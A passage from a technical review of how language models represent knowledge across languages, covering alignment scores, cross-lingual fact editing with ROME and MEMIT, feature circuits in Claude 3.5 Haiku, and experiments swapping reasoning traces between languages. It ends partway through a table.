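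How aligned two languages appear also depends on how sentences are converted into vectors. In *From Neurons to Semantics*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) represented sentences by which neurons were active instead of by hidden states. They compared the two methods in Llama 3.1 8B by matching English sentences with their translations into widely used languages, in both directions. On the Tatoeba dataset, 17% of the matches were correct with hidden states and 58% with neurons. On Flores-200, the two methods were nearly equal, at 84% and 87%.

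Their alignment score correlated at 0.96 with accuracy on multilingual benchmarks, but at 0.85 with how well a model applied training in one language to others. The gap may not mean much because the tasks differ, but one explanation could be that alignment scores partly reflect how well a model knows a language in general.

### Training models to be better aligned

In *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Liu and Niehues (2025) studied training transfer more directly. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on slot filling, the task of labeling the parts of a request, such as the time in "wake me at seven". They trained the models in five high-resource languages and tested them in 25 others.

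Languages with better alignment in the middle layers before fine-tuning had higher scores afterwards. The correlation was 0.56 for Llama and 0.70 for Qwen, so alignment accounted for about 31% and 49% of the variation between languages. Both correlations are well below MEXA's 0.90, but they come from a different task, in which the models had to answer in a strict format.

The researchers went on to add a second training objective, which made the middle-layer hidden states of translated sentences more similar to each other than to those of unrelated sentences. They applied it to English paired with five languages that had poor transfer. F1, the score for slot filling, runs from 0 to 100:

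| Result | Llama 3, fine-tuning only | Llama 3, with alignment | Qwen 2.5, fine-tuning only | Qwen 2.5, with alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translations matched correctly | 39.4% | 73.2% | 20.9% | 20.5% |
| F1 in the five aligned languages | 51.7 | 55.5 | 41.6 | 46.5 |
| F1 in 15 languages without slot-filling data | 60.2 | 61.7 | 53.5 | 55.3 |

Aligning the languages improved transfer modestly, and the ten languages that were in neither kind of training gained only 0.4 points on average. But the gains don't follow the measured alignment. Qwen gained slightly more in F1 than Llama, even though Llama matched almost twice as many translations as before and Qwen matched no more. The matching score is an average over many layers and language pairs, so it could hide an improvement in Qwen's middle layers. Or the additional text in the five languages may have helped regardless of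 the alignment.

In machine translation, Qwen showed the reverse. It matched 76% of translations instead of 39%, but the quality of its translations in new languages stayed almost the same. Better alignment, as measured by these scores, is apparently neither necessary nor sufficient for better transfer.

### Is English enough as the reference?

Most alignment scores compare every language with English. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) studies other pairs, using prompts with worked examples in one language and a question in another. Performance was more closely related to the alignment between the two languages in the model's last layer than to their linguistic similarity, although the strength of the link varied by model and task.

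Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, compared 27 ways of scoring alignment in 44 languages. They tested a base version and an instruction-tuned version of three recent models. For each version, this is the highest correlation that any score reached between alignment with English and Belebele accuracy:

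| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Alignment with English is still a good predictor in these newer models, though less reliably for Gemma. No single score was best for all of them. Choosing the best of 27 scores on the same data also makes the figures somewhat too high, and a score chosen in advance would probably do worse.

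Translation offers a way to ask whether English matters even when neither language is English. Al Ali and colleagues predicted the quality of translations from a weighted sum of three alignments:

α · (source with English) + β · (English with target) + (1 − α − β) · (source with target)

The researchers measured translation quality by how much the source sentence raised the model's probability for the translation. This measure is easier to compare between target languages than the usual score, which is based on matching characters. For Qwen3 and Gemma 3, the best predictions of quality gave the direct alignment between source and target a weight of only 0 to 12%. The researchers take this as new evidence that models use English as an internal pivot.

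Alignment with English may instead be a proxy for alignment in general. In Qwen3, with MEXA's way of averaging tokens, a language's alignment with English correlated at about 0.95 with its average alignment with all the other languages. If English gives the cleanest measurement of how well the model handles a language, the direct alignment will add little to the prediction whether or not the model passes through English. Replacing English with French or Spanish in the formula would test this. If the predictions were just as accurate, they would not be evidence for a pivot through English in particular.

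The result also depends on the measure of quality. With the character-based score, the researchers could compare only two of the three alignments, source with English and source with target. For Gemma 3, the best predictions came from placing 64% to 72% of the weight on the alignment of source with target. For the other models, most or all of the weight was still on the alignment with English.

For seven pairs of closely related languages, the direct alignment received a weight of 84% to 88% even with the first measure of quality. Fourteen translation directions are very few for choosing among so many scores and weights, and related languages share many tokens, which may distort the measure. But a model could plausibly translate directly between languages that are nearly the same and use a more general representation for less similar ones.

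## CLIKE: editing a fact in one language and checking the others

A model that names London as Alan Turing's birthplace in both English and Hebrew may store this fact once and use it for both, or it may store it twice. One way to find out is to edit the fact in English and check whether the Hebrew answer changes too.

*Beneath the Surface of Consistency* applies this test to six models and 13 languages, using its dataset CLIKE (Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing). The scale is far larger than that of the 2023 case study, which made six edits to BLOOM-3b.

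### How ROME and MEMIT change a fact

Every layer of a language model has a feed-forward block that processes each token separately. The first half of the block turns the token's hidden state into a vector k, and the second half multiplies k by a weight matrix W. Editing methods treat the block as a lookup table, with k as the key and the result, Wk, as the value. At the last token of "Alan Turing", the key identifies Turing and the value adds information about him to the hidden state.

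To move Turing's birthplace to Paris, the editing method ROME takes three steps:

1. It runs the English prompt and records the key k₁ at the last token of the name, in one chosen layer.
2. It searches for a new value v* that makes the model answer "Paris".
3. It changes W so that k₁ now produces v*, while altering the values of other keys as little as possible.

MEMIT, a later method, does this for many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers.

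The new weights also affect keys that resemble k₁. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, give a formula for how much. If r = v* − Wk₁ is the change for the English prompt, a prompt with the key k₂ receives α · r, where

α = (k₁ᵀ C⁻¹ k₂) / (k₁ᵀ C⁻¹ k₁)

and C is a matrix that describes the keys produced by ordinary text. Take a simplified case without C, in which the English key is (2, 1). A French prompt with the key (2, 0) receives 4/5 of the change, and a Hebrew prompt with the key (0, 1) receives only 1/5. The formula contains nothing about where the model originally stored the fact, which matters for interpreting the results.

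### Consistency and sharing

Ifergan and colleagues compare two quantities for a source language s and a target language t. Their measure of consistency is the same as positive transfer from s to t. Their measure of sharing applies the same kind of ratio to edits:

sharing = (edits that work in both s and t) / (edits that work in s)

An edit "works" in a language if the model gives the new, false answer there.

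The paper illustrates the difference with Turing's birthplace and the footballer Lionel Messi's sport. With invented new answers, the two cases look like this:

| Fact | Answer before, in both languages | English answer after an English edit | Hebrew answer after the same edit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turing's birthplace | London | Paris | Paris | Consistent and shared |
| Messi's sport | football | tennis | football | Consistent, not shared |

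If these were the only two facts, consistency would be 100% and sharing 50%.

### The experiment

CLIKE has about 35,000 facts covering 14 relations, such as birth year, musical instrument and the author of a book. Each relation has three wordings in every language, corrected by professional translators or native speakers. The researchers count seven scripts among the 13 languages, treating Hindi and Bengali as sharing a script, although Bengali has its own.

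All six models have 7 billion parameters. BLOOM is multilingual, Qwen covers mainly Chinese and English, and Llama 2 and Mistral are English-centric. The other two are a version of Llama 2 trained further on Chinese and English, and a version of Mistral trained further on Hebrew and English.

In each language, the researchers chose 500 facts that the model knew and replaced the right answer with a wrong one from the same relation, such as another city. They then asked the model about each fact in every language and in all its wordings. They did this with MEMIT, ROME and ordinary fine-tuning on the new statement. The three methods' results had a correlation of 0.87, so the paper mainly reports the MEMIT results.

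### Consistency without sharing

In all four main models, the average fact was consistent across more languages than the average edit reached:

| Model | Languages in which the model knows a fact | Languages an edit reaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral | 2.77 | 1.96 |
| BLOOM | 2.57 | 1.53 |
| Llama 2 | 2.55 | 1.58 |
| Qwen | 1.91 | 1.54 |

Both counts include the first language. BLOOM therefore knew a typical fact in about 1.6 additional languages, but an edit reached only about 0.5.

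The gap was largest between languages with different scripts. For such pairs, BLOOM averaged 36% for consistency and 8.4% for sharing, the highest averages of any model. Within scripts, Mistral had the highest averages, at 54.7% and 37.6%. Single pairs show the contrast more clearly. These are BLOOM's results for edits in five languages, with English as the target:

| Language of the edit | Consistency with English | Sharing with English | Edits that also work in other wordings of the same language |
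| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 74% | 67% | 68% |
| French | 68% | 51% | 71% |
| Russian | 76% | 45% | 59% |
| Arabic | 62% | 1% | 72% |
| Chinese | 51% | 2% | 63% |

Spanish edits worked in English almost as often as in other Spanish wordings, while Chinese edits hardly ever worked in English. BLOOM's accuracy in English was only 17%, so 51% consistency is far above the baseline. But the model may have learned the best-known facts separately in each language.

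Russian is a partial exception to the pattern that script matters. BLOOM knew only 4% of the facts in Russian, and those may mostly be facts that carry over easily between languages, such as years written in digits.

Consistency and edit transfer can rank language pairs in opposite orders. Mistral's Russian answers were more consistent with its English answers (70%) than with its Ukrainian ones (41%), but edits made in Russian carried over to Ukrainian (45%) more often than to English (31%).

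Further training in two languages didn't close the gap. For the Llama 2 model with additional Chinese training, consistency from English to Chinese was 22%, but sharing was only 4%. For the Hebrew version of Mistral, the figures from English to Hebrew were 18% and 6%.

The sharing score also counts edits to facts that the model never got right in the target language, so a low score alone doesn't show that consistent facts have separate copies. But even if all of BLOOM's 8.4% came from facts it got right in both languages, those edits would cover only about a quarter of the 36% that were consistent.

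### How much could sharing add?

On average, the four main models gave 42.5% of the facts correctly in at least one language, 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% in a typical language. If each model could give in its best language every fact it gave correctly in any language, average accuracy there would rise from 27.6% to 42.5%, a relative gain of 54%.

The abstract of the published version gives the possible gain as up to 150%, but the body gives it as 53%. The researchers probably mistook a ratio of about 150% for an increase of 150%.

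Even 54% may be too high. A fact counts as known in a language if the model gets it right in any of the three wordings. With about nine languages per fact, the model has about 27 chances to answer correctly in at least one language, but only three in its best language. Some of the extra correct answers will be lucky guesses, especially for relations with few possible answers, such as continents. But direct questions can also miss facts that a model recalls when it works through another language, as Diskind and colleagues found on CLIKE.

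### Edits tied to a wording or a name

An edit might fail to reach Hebrew because it changed only the model's response to one English sentence. The three editing methods differ greatly in this respect. These are the results for English edits in BLOOM:

| Method | Exact English prompt | Other English wordings | French | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 99% | 6% | 4% | 1% |
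| ROME | 78% | 44% | 25% | 6% |
| MEMIT | 92% | 82% | 42% | 5% |

Fine-tuning almost always changed BLOOM's answer to the exact prompt but rarely changed its answer to another English wording of the same question. This doesn't mean that BLOOM stores a separate fact for each English wording, so the 4% for French isn't evidence of separate storage by language either. The correlation of 0.87 shows that the methods give similar results for which language pairs share more, but not for how much they share.

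With the three methods, the edit's effect in French was 67%, 57% and 51% of its effect on other wordings in the same language as the edit, while its effect in Chinese was at most 17%. The difference between French and Chinese therefore can't be due to wording alone.

The spelling of names alone could still explain why edits spread between languages that share a script but not across scripts, even if the model looks up the birthplace in one shared location. "Alan Turing" has the same spelling in English and French, so it produces similar keys. In Chinese, the name has different characters and probably a very different key. Putting the Latin spelling into a Chinese sentence would test this explanation. However, the 2023 case study used names with the same tokens in every language, and its edits still failed in Hungarian and Greek, so spelling is probably not the whole explanation.

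The kind of answer matters too. Birth years and birth cities are about equally common in CLIKE, but birth years make up 7.8% of the shared facts and birth cities only 0.9%. Countries of tourist attractions, one of the rarest relations, make up 28.3%. The model may have recalled fewer birth cities to begin with, but it may also have misspelled unfamiliar city names in another script. The researchers counted only exact matches, so a misspelled city would look like an edit that didn't spread.

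### Covering up a fact without erasing it

The test also works only if the edit overwrites the stored fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) give good reason to doubt this. They first used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, an English model with 6 billion parameters. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer produces the answer, then restores the original hidden states a few layers at a time to see which ones bring the answer back.

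At the layer ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). If editing worked by overwriting the fact, it should have succeeded best in the layers where tracing finds that fact. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and the tracing results added only 0.1 percentage points. ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time in every layer the researchers tried except the last. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others.

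More recent work found the original facts still present after editing. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, edited GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B with ROME and MEMIT. They then searched an edited layer for a small set of weights whose removal would undo many different edits. Removing 4.5% to 15.3% of the layer's weights made the models prefer the original answer again for 68% to 82% of edits not used in the search. Because removing the same weights worked for all these facts, the removal can't have supplied the answers, so the models must have kept them.

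Holmov and colleagues explain that an edit adds a strong signal, and later layers attend to it so heavily that they no longer use the original fact. This signal can fail even in English. In an example from *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025), an edited Llama 3 model gives the new answer about the US president, but gives the old one when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first.

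A model may therefore store a fact once for several languages even if an edit in one language doesn't spread to the others. For example, it might use the same stored fact about Turing in English and Hebrew. The English edit would add a signal that blocks this fact, but if the Hebrew name didn't trigger that signal, the model would still answer "London" in Hebrew. Ifergan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have several pathways to an answer and that their methods may miss some of them.

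Two other studies make this possibility more plausible. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) copied hidden states from the last token of an English prompt into prompts in other languages. They conclude that models represent the subject and the relation in largely the same way in every language, and that only the last step of extracting the answer depends on the language. Wang et al. (2025) likewise find that models keep facts in a language-independent form through most layers, and that many errors arise when the final layers switch to the output language.

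### Newer models

Later editing studies find a similar barrier between distant languages. Verma and colleagues made English edits in Llama 3.1 8B with AlphaEdit, a variant of MEMIT designed to better preserve existing knowledge. They measured how often the new answer was more probable than the old one after the edit. On one set of facts, it was more probable 97% of the time in English and 90% in German, but only 59% in Hindi, 58% in Chinese and 54% in Urdu. The score compares just two answers, so it can be well above zero without any transfer, for instance if the model never knew the original fact in Urdu.

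They also tested whether dissimilar keys were the cause. They trained the model to give translated facts more similar hidden states, which greatly increased α, the share of the English change that reaches another language. These are the results with ROME:

| Language | α before | α after | New answer preferred, before | New answer preferred, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 0.21 | 0.86 | 73% | 61% |
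| Hindi | 0.03 | 0.62 | 50% | 50% |
| Urdu | 0.02 | 0.52 | 47% | 59% |
| Chinese | 0.09 | 0.58 | 34% | 40% |

After the training, far more of the change carried over to each language, but the new answer replaced the old one clearly more often only in Urdu and Chinese. These small effects suggest that similar keys are not enough to make an edit work in other languages, but they are hard to interpret because ROME worked only 51% of the time in English in this setup before the training.

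Verma and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the direction of the change. For each fact, they calculated the change that a direct edit in the target language would make, and most of it pointed in a direction that the English change didn't cover. Choosing the best layer for each fact reduced this mismatch only slightly, and Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model from 2025, had the same mismatch. One possible reason is that an edit partly pushes the model towards particular output words, and "Paris" is a different word in Hindi. The researchers say that their results don't rule out shared representations.

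Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, started from Chinese facts instead of translating English ones. They wrote 1,010 items on subjects such as Chinese literature and history, added English versions, and edited 1,000 facts at a time. For Llama 3 8B with MEMIT, these are the shares of answer tokens that matched the new answer:

| Language of the edits | Chinese questions | English questions |
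| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 63% | 20% |
| English | 44% | 75% |
| Both | 63% | 73% |

The 44% probably reflects little transfer from English to Chinese. A third method, PMET, had almost no effect on this model and scored 42% to 43% in Chinese and 20% in English, whichever language the edits were in. The unedited model would probably score about the same, since wrong answers can share tokens with the new answer. If so, MEMIT's edits changed almost nothing in the other language. Hu and colleagues could even give the same fact different new answers in Chinese and English.

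They infer that the model stores Chinese and English knowledge in separate subspaces. Their results show that the edits are separate but, as with CLIKE, the original facts may lie elsewhere. Whether an edit carries over to other languages also depends on the editing method. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports that edits made with its method, LangEdit, can carry over to languages in which the fact was not edited.

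### Edits that spread without a shared fact

A successful edit in another language is also weaker evidence of a shared stored fact than it seems. Of the facts Mistral got right in Russian, it got only 30% right in Bulgarian, yet 41% of its Russian edits worked in Bulgarian. Some of these edits must therefore have produced a new Bulgarian answer where Mistral had not given the right one before. In those cases, Mistral can't have been using one stored fact to answer correctly in both languages. A simpler explanation is that Russian and Bulgarian spell many names alike, so a Bulgarian question triggers the Russian edit.

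*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) raises a related doubt about whether edits change facts at all. In one example, an edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. In the paper's tests, edited models tended to give the new answer even when the question contained "is not" instead of "is". Such an edit seems to link a name to an output word, and that link could easily spread to any language that spells the name the same way.

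## Circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku and swapped reasoning traces

Changing a single concept while the model processes a prompt is a more precise test than fact editing or activation patching. Editing a fact may only hide the old answer, and activation patching replaces a whole hidden state at once.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports such experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

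### Features and attribution graphs

A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate Haiku's feed-forward blocks with 30 million simpler units called features. A feature's activation is

z = max(0, w · h + b),

where h is the hidden state entering the block, and w and b are numbers that the transcoder learns. When z is above zero, the feature adds a fixed vector, multiplied by z, to the output of its own layer and another to the output of each later layer. Few features are active at once, and many respond to something a person can name, such as the word "small" or a request for an opposite.

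An attribution graph is a map of the features that led to one answer. Each link shows how much one feature raised or lowered the activation of another feature or the score of an output word. The researchers removed the weak links and grouped similar features by hand.

The map is incomplete because the transcoder imitates Haiku imperfectly and doesn't explain how attention moves information between tokens. The researchers say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are success cases. They checked the graphs by changing the features in Haiku itself and seeing whether its output changed as predicted.

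### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Haiku had to complete the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs were very similar. Features for smallness and opposites led to features for largeness. In parallel, other features tracked the prompt's language, for instance by responding to a French opening quotation mark, and helped turn "large" into a word in that language.

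The researchers then replaced one ingredient at a time:

| Change | Where in the model | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Opposite" to "synonym" | Middle layers, last token | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| "Small" to "hot" | Early layers, the token for "small" | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| One language to another | First few layers, last token | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

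The features for "synonym" and "hot" came from English prompts, yet they led Haiku to produce French words in the French prompt and Chinese words in the Chinese one. A model with separate English and French parts would not respond like this. The swap to "hot" is especially good evidence because the new features represented the word in the question, not the answer, so Haiku still had to find the opposite of "hot" and express it in French.

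The swap to "synonym" only worked when the features were activated unnaturally strongly. The researchers used six times the activation that these features had in the English prompt, and the output began to change at about four times. This threshold was similar in all three languages, which fits a shared mechanism, but such strong activation may also have effects that don't occur in normal use.

Haiku also used different selections of the shared features for each prompt. Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 mattered enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. And the task is very easy, so how Haiku gets a common word right in three widely used languages may not reveal much about why a model fails on a harder question in Yoruba.

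### Overlap between languages

To see how general the sharing is, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each layer, they calculated

overlap = (features active in both versions) / (features active in at least one).

If a paragraph activates 400 features in English and 500 in Chinese, with 300 in common, the overlap is 300 of the 600 distinct features, or 50%. Two unrelated paragraphs with the same feature counts might have only 100 in common, an overlap of 100/800, or 12.5%. The researchers used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline because some features are active in almost any text.

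Feature overlap between languages was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, particularly for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, two pairs that don't share an alphabet. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model.

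The meaning of shared features matters as much as their number. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines features that are active in several languages while models reason. The most consistently shared include features for sentence-final punctuation and for verbs that introduce an answer. Sharing also varied by model family. Gemma models shared about 90% of their features, while in Qwen models the share rose from layer to layer.

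Sharing between languages can be much lower for a particular kind of content, such as slang. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) lists the 100 features most associated with slang in each of English, Hebrew and Russian. At one layer, 9 features were on all three lists, 32 were on two and 209 were on only one. When the examples were randomly relabelled, an average of only 0.7 features were on all three lists, so chance doesn't explain the overlap of 9.

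English has a special role in Haiku despite the shared features. The features for "large" often push directly towards the English word, whereas the French and Chinese words depend more on extra features that convert the concept into that language. Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output of a multilingual representation. Wendler and colleagues proposed something similar for Llama 2.

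### Models trained with little or no English

A model might need a dominant language to develop shared features. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues tested this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) by training small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20% to 90% of the text, depending on the model, and one other model was trained on only the other four languages.

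They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages. If p_l is the share of the feature's active text samples that are in language l, the score for five languages is

−(Σ p_l · log p_l) / log 5.

A feature scores 1 if it is active equally often in all five languages, 0 if it is active only in French, and 0.43 if its activity is split equally between French and English.

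In the 12-layer models, scores were low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The pattern appeared with every mixture of languages, including the one without English, so English isn't necessary for it. The researchers call the shared space a fundamental architectural property, which is a strong claim to base on models with about 178 million parameters. Their four-layer models didn't show the pattern at all.

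As the share of English in the training text grew, the overlap between the language-specific features of English and those of the other languages rose from 77% to 84%. The other languages overlapped more with one another (89%), which we would not expect if English were the hub connecting them.

### Do larger models share more?

The comparison between Haiku and the smaller model seems to contradict Lim and colleagues, who argue that larger models process each language more separately. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) gives some support to Anthropic's result, as it found that features for toxic text overlapped somewhat more between languages in Qwen3 8B than in Qwen3 1.7B. These two models belong to the same family, so they probably differ less in ways other than size, but toxicity is a narrow subject.

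Both findings could be correct because they come from different measurements. Lindsey and colleagues count shared features, while Lim and colleagues use the logit lens to compare how close a hidden state is to the Swahili and English versions of the answer options. Suppose a small model has 40 features active in both languages and 60 more active in each language alone, an overlap of 25%. A large model has 120 shared features and 80 more in each language alone, an overlap of 43%. If the large model's 80 Swahili-only features push strongly towards Swahili words, the logit lens will show a hidden state closer to the Swahili options, even though the large model has three times as many shared features as the small one.

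The experiments also differed in their texts and languages. Lindsey and colleagues used ordinary paragraphs in three languages with plenty of training text. Lim and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in up to 122 language variants and examined the model just before it answered. A large model could represent French and Chinese text much as it represents English text, keep Yoruba more separate, and switch to the question's language early when it has to answer.

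Finally, Haiku and the smaller model may differ in training data or in the quality of their transcoders as well as in size, and these differences could also affect the overlap. Anthropic doesn't disclose either model's parameter count. Lim and colleagues compared three sizes within each of two families, which is a better way to isolate the effect of size.

An experiment like the swap from "small" to "hot" could decide the question. Researchers could ask the Gemma 2 models, in Swahili, for the capital of Canada, and replace the early hidden states for "Canada" with those for "Egypt" from an English prompt. A model that uses the same stored fact in both languages should answer "Kairo", the Swahili name for Cairo. The test should include only facts that each model gets right in both languages, since larger models would otherwise do better by knowing more. If the swap worked more often in the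 27-billion-parameter model than in the 2-billion one, larger models would share more of what matters for transfer, whatever the logit lens shows. If it worked less often, Lim and colleagues would be right that larger models share less.

### From a correct concept to a wrong word

A model that shares facts between languages can still give different answers if it fails to express a fact in one of them. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Lost in Multilinguality*. When Llama 2 is asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the logit lens shows "Ottawa" in English in the middle layers, but the model answers with the Chinese name for Toronto.

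They studied such errors with KLAR, a set of 2,619 facts in 17 languages drawn from BMLAMA. They rewrote the questions so that the answer always comes last, and dropped relations with several correct answers, such as which country borders another. They also judged whole answers instead of first tokens, which matters in Chinese, where "Antarctica" and "South America" begin with the same character.

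Wang and colleagues compared hidden states between languages to find out what the model does at each layer. They used three conditions: the same fact, different facts of the same kind (the capitals of Canada and Spain), and facts of different kinds. In Llama 2 7B, hidden states for facts of different kinds separated at around layer 9, which suggests that the model had identified the kind of fact requested. Those for different facts of the same kind began to separate at layer 12, as the model retrieved the particular answer. Hidden states for the same fact remained similar across languages until about layer 28 of 32, when the model moved to the output language. BLOOM-560m went through the same stages, and the last began at layer 19 of 24.

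When the models answered wrongly, the correct answer still rose in the rankings in the middle layers, both in English and in the language of the question. A wrong answer overtook it only near the end. Wang and colleagues conclude that the late change of language is the main point of failure. However, these rankings are averages, so they don't show how many errors arise this way. To find out, we would need the share of wrong answers for which the correct one had ranked first earlier.

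They also tried to repair the late step. For each language, they fitted a linear function that predicts the final hidden state from an earlier one,

h_final ≈ W · h_early + b,

using 25 correctly answered questions for each kind of fact. The function then replaced the last layers. These are the average accuracies across languages:

| Method | Llama 2 7B | BLOOM-560m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 71.5% | 43.2% |
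| Linear shortcut | 76.1% | 51.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the same number of examples | 72.3% | 31.7% |
| Translating the question into English and the answer back | 53.9% | 28.0% |
| Reading the answer at the earlier layer and translating it | 13.9% | 15.7% |

The shortcut's gains suggest that the last layers spoil some correct answers. The 13.9% in the bottom row may be only weak evidence against this explanation. If the explanation is right, the correct answer should already be present at the earlier layer, but for Llama 2 that is layer 30, after the change of language has begun, and the most probable token there may be only part of a word. Reading the answer at layer 27 would be a fairer test.

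Other evidence also points to the late layers, though not only to them. When Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Arabic, Chinese or German, its features changed most in the last layers. Arabic also caused difficulty in the first layers, where the model had to reassemble words that the tokenizer had often split into small fragments.

On tests answered with a letter, such as Belebele and mMMLU, the failure must occur before the model selects the letter. For those tests, Lim and colleagues found that reading the hidden states with the English options was usually more accurate and stable than reading them with the options in the question's language.

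### Separating the language of an answer from its content

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used activation patching to find where a model determines the content and language of its output. They chose sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the last token of the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time.

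The copied state could carry the meaning of the sentence or just the instruction to write English. To distinguish the two, they repeated the test with a state from an unrelated sentence and with averages over many sentences. An effect that also occurs with these can't depend on the content. These are the layers at which each effect began:

| Model | Layers in total | Output switches to English | Content carries over | Output switches to a closely related language |
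| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The order is the same in all three models, although the switch to English is gradual in Llama. Qian and Scherrer conclude that a model first defaults to English, then adds content, and finally settles on the output language. The late stage agrees with the findings of Wang and colleagues. The English default is less certain, because the good runs in these tests had English as their target. The tests show that an instruction to write English takes effect early, but a model asked for Chinese may not start with English.

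The last column is also based on few successes. In Gemma, a state from a translation into Swedish changed the output from Norwegian to Swedish at most 12% of the time, so most of the information about which of the two languages to write must be elsewhere, such as at other tokens.

They ran the same test on 943 Belebele cases that Gemma had answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Copying the state from the correct run gave an accuracy of 22% at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying states from unrelated questions never gave an accuracy much above chance. But unlike Ravisankar and colleagues' control, this one didn't match the unrelated questions to the tested ones by correct letter, so the content that arrives at layer 17 may be little more than the letter of the answer.

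### Reasoning in the language of the question

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can swap this text between languages without editing hidden states directly. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) swapped the written reasoning, which they call a thinking trace, in open models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families.

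They first had to make the models reason in the language of the question. Simply asking often failed, because the models went on reasoning in English. It worked much better to write the first words of the trace for the model in the desired language. For Qwen3 14B, this had a large effect on the Swahili version of MMMLU. The last two rows follow from the reported accuracies and overlap:

| | Asked to reason in Swahili | First words written in Swahili |
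| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the reasoning in Swahili | 2% | 96% |
| Accuracy in Swahili | 48% | 24% |
| COverlap with English | 54% | 23% |
| Positive transfer from English | 57% | 25% |
| Baseline for positive transfer | 48% | 24% |

When the model reasoned in Swahili, it did no better than guessing and its positive transfer fell to the baseline, even though its weights were the same. A consistency score for a reasoning model may therefore depend heavily on whether the model reasons in English, so studies should report the language of the traces along with the score.

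### Swapping the traces

For the swaps, Zhao and colleagues used MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. They gave the model a problem in one language with its own trace from another, and it had to answer immediately. These are the accuracies for the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Qwen2.5, with traces it had written in the language shown:

| Language of the trace | English question | Chinese question | German question | Swahili question | Telugu question |
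| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 86% | 86% | 70% | 85% | 85% |
| Chinese | 87% | 87% | 74% | 87% | 87% |
| Swahili | 33% | 34% | 30% | 26% | 28% |
| Telugu | 41% | 40% | 32% | 37% | 38% |

Accuracy depended mostly on the language of the trace and much less on the language of the question. With a Chinese trace, the model answered Telugu questions as accurately as Chinese ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that reasoning quality differs greatly between languages.

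They also note that the question's language itself affects accuracy, since with Swahili traces the model scored 33% on English questions and only 26% on Swahili ones. The German column suggests that part of this effect has little to do with reasoning. With the same English traces, the model scored 70% in German and 85% in Swahili, even though it handles Swahili far worse than German. The most likely cause is a problem with the format of its German answers or with how the scoring program read them.

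In another version of the test, the researchers translated all the traces into English before swapping them. This should have helped a great deal if the model's only problem was reading Swahili and Telugu. Averaged over the question languages, accuracy rose from 31% to 32% with the Swahili traces and fell from 39% to 35% with the Telugu ones. Zhao and colleagues write that the translated traces usually worked better, but for this model only the Swahili ones did. The mathematics in the traces was evidently bad, and translation couldn't correct it.

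### Whether answers depend on the trace

A complete trace usually contains the result, so a model can score well after a swap by copying a number. To see how much the models copy, Zhao and colleagues changed a number in the last sentence of the trace. This is how often the final answer matched the false number:

| Model | English | German | Swahili | Thai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 7B | 56% | 57% | 53% | 59% |
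| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 14B | 26% | 50% | 59% | 62% |
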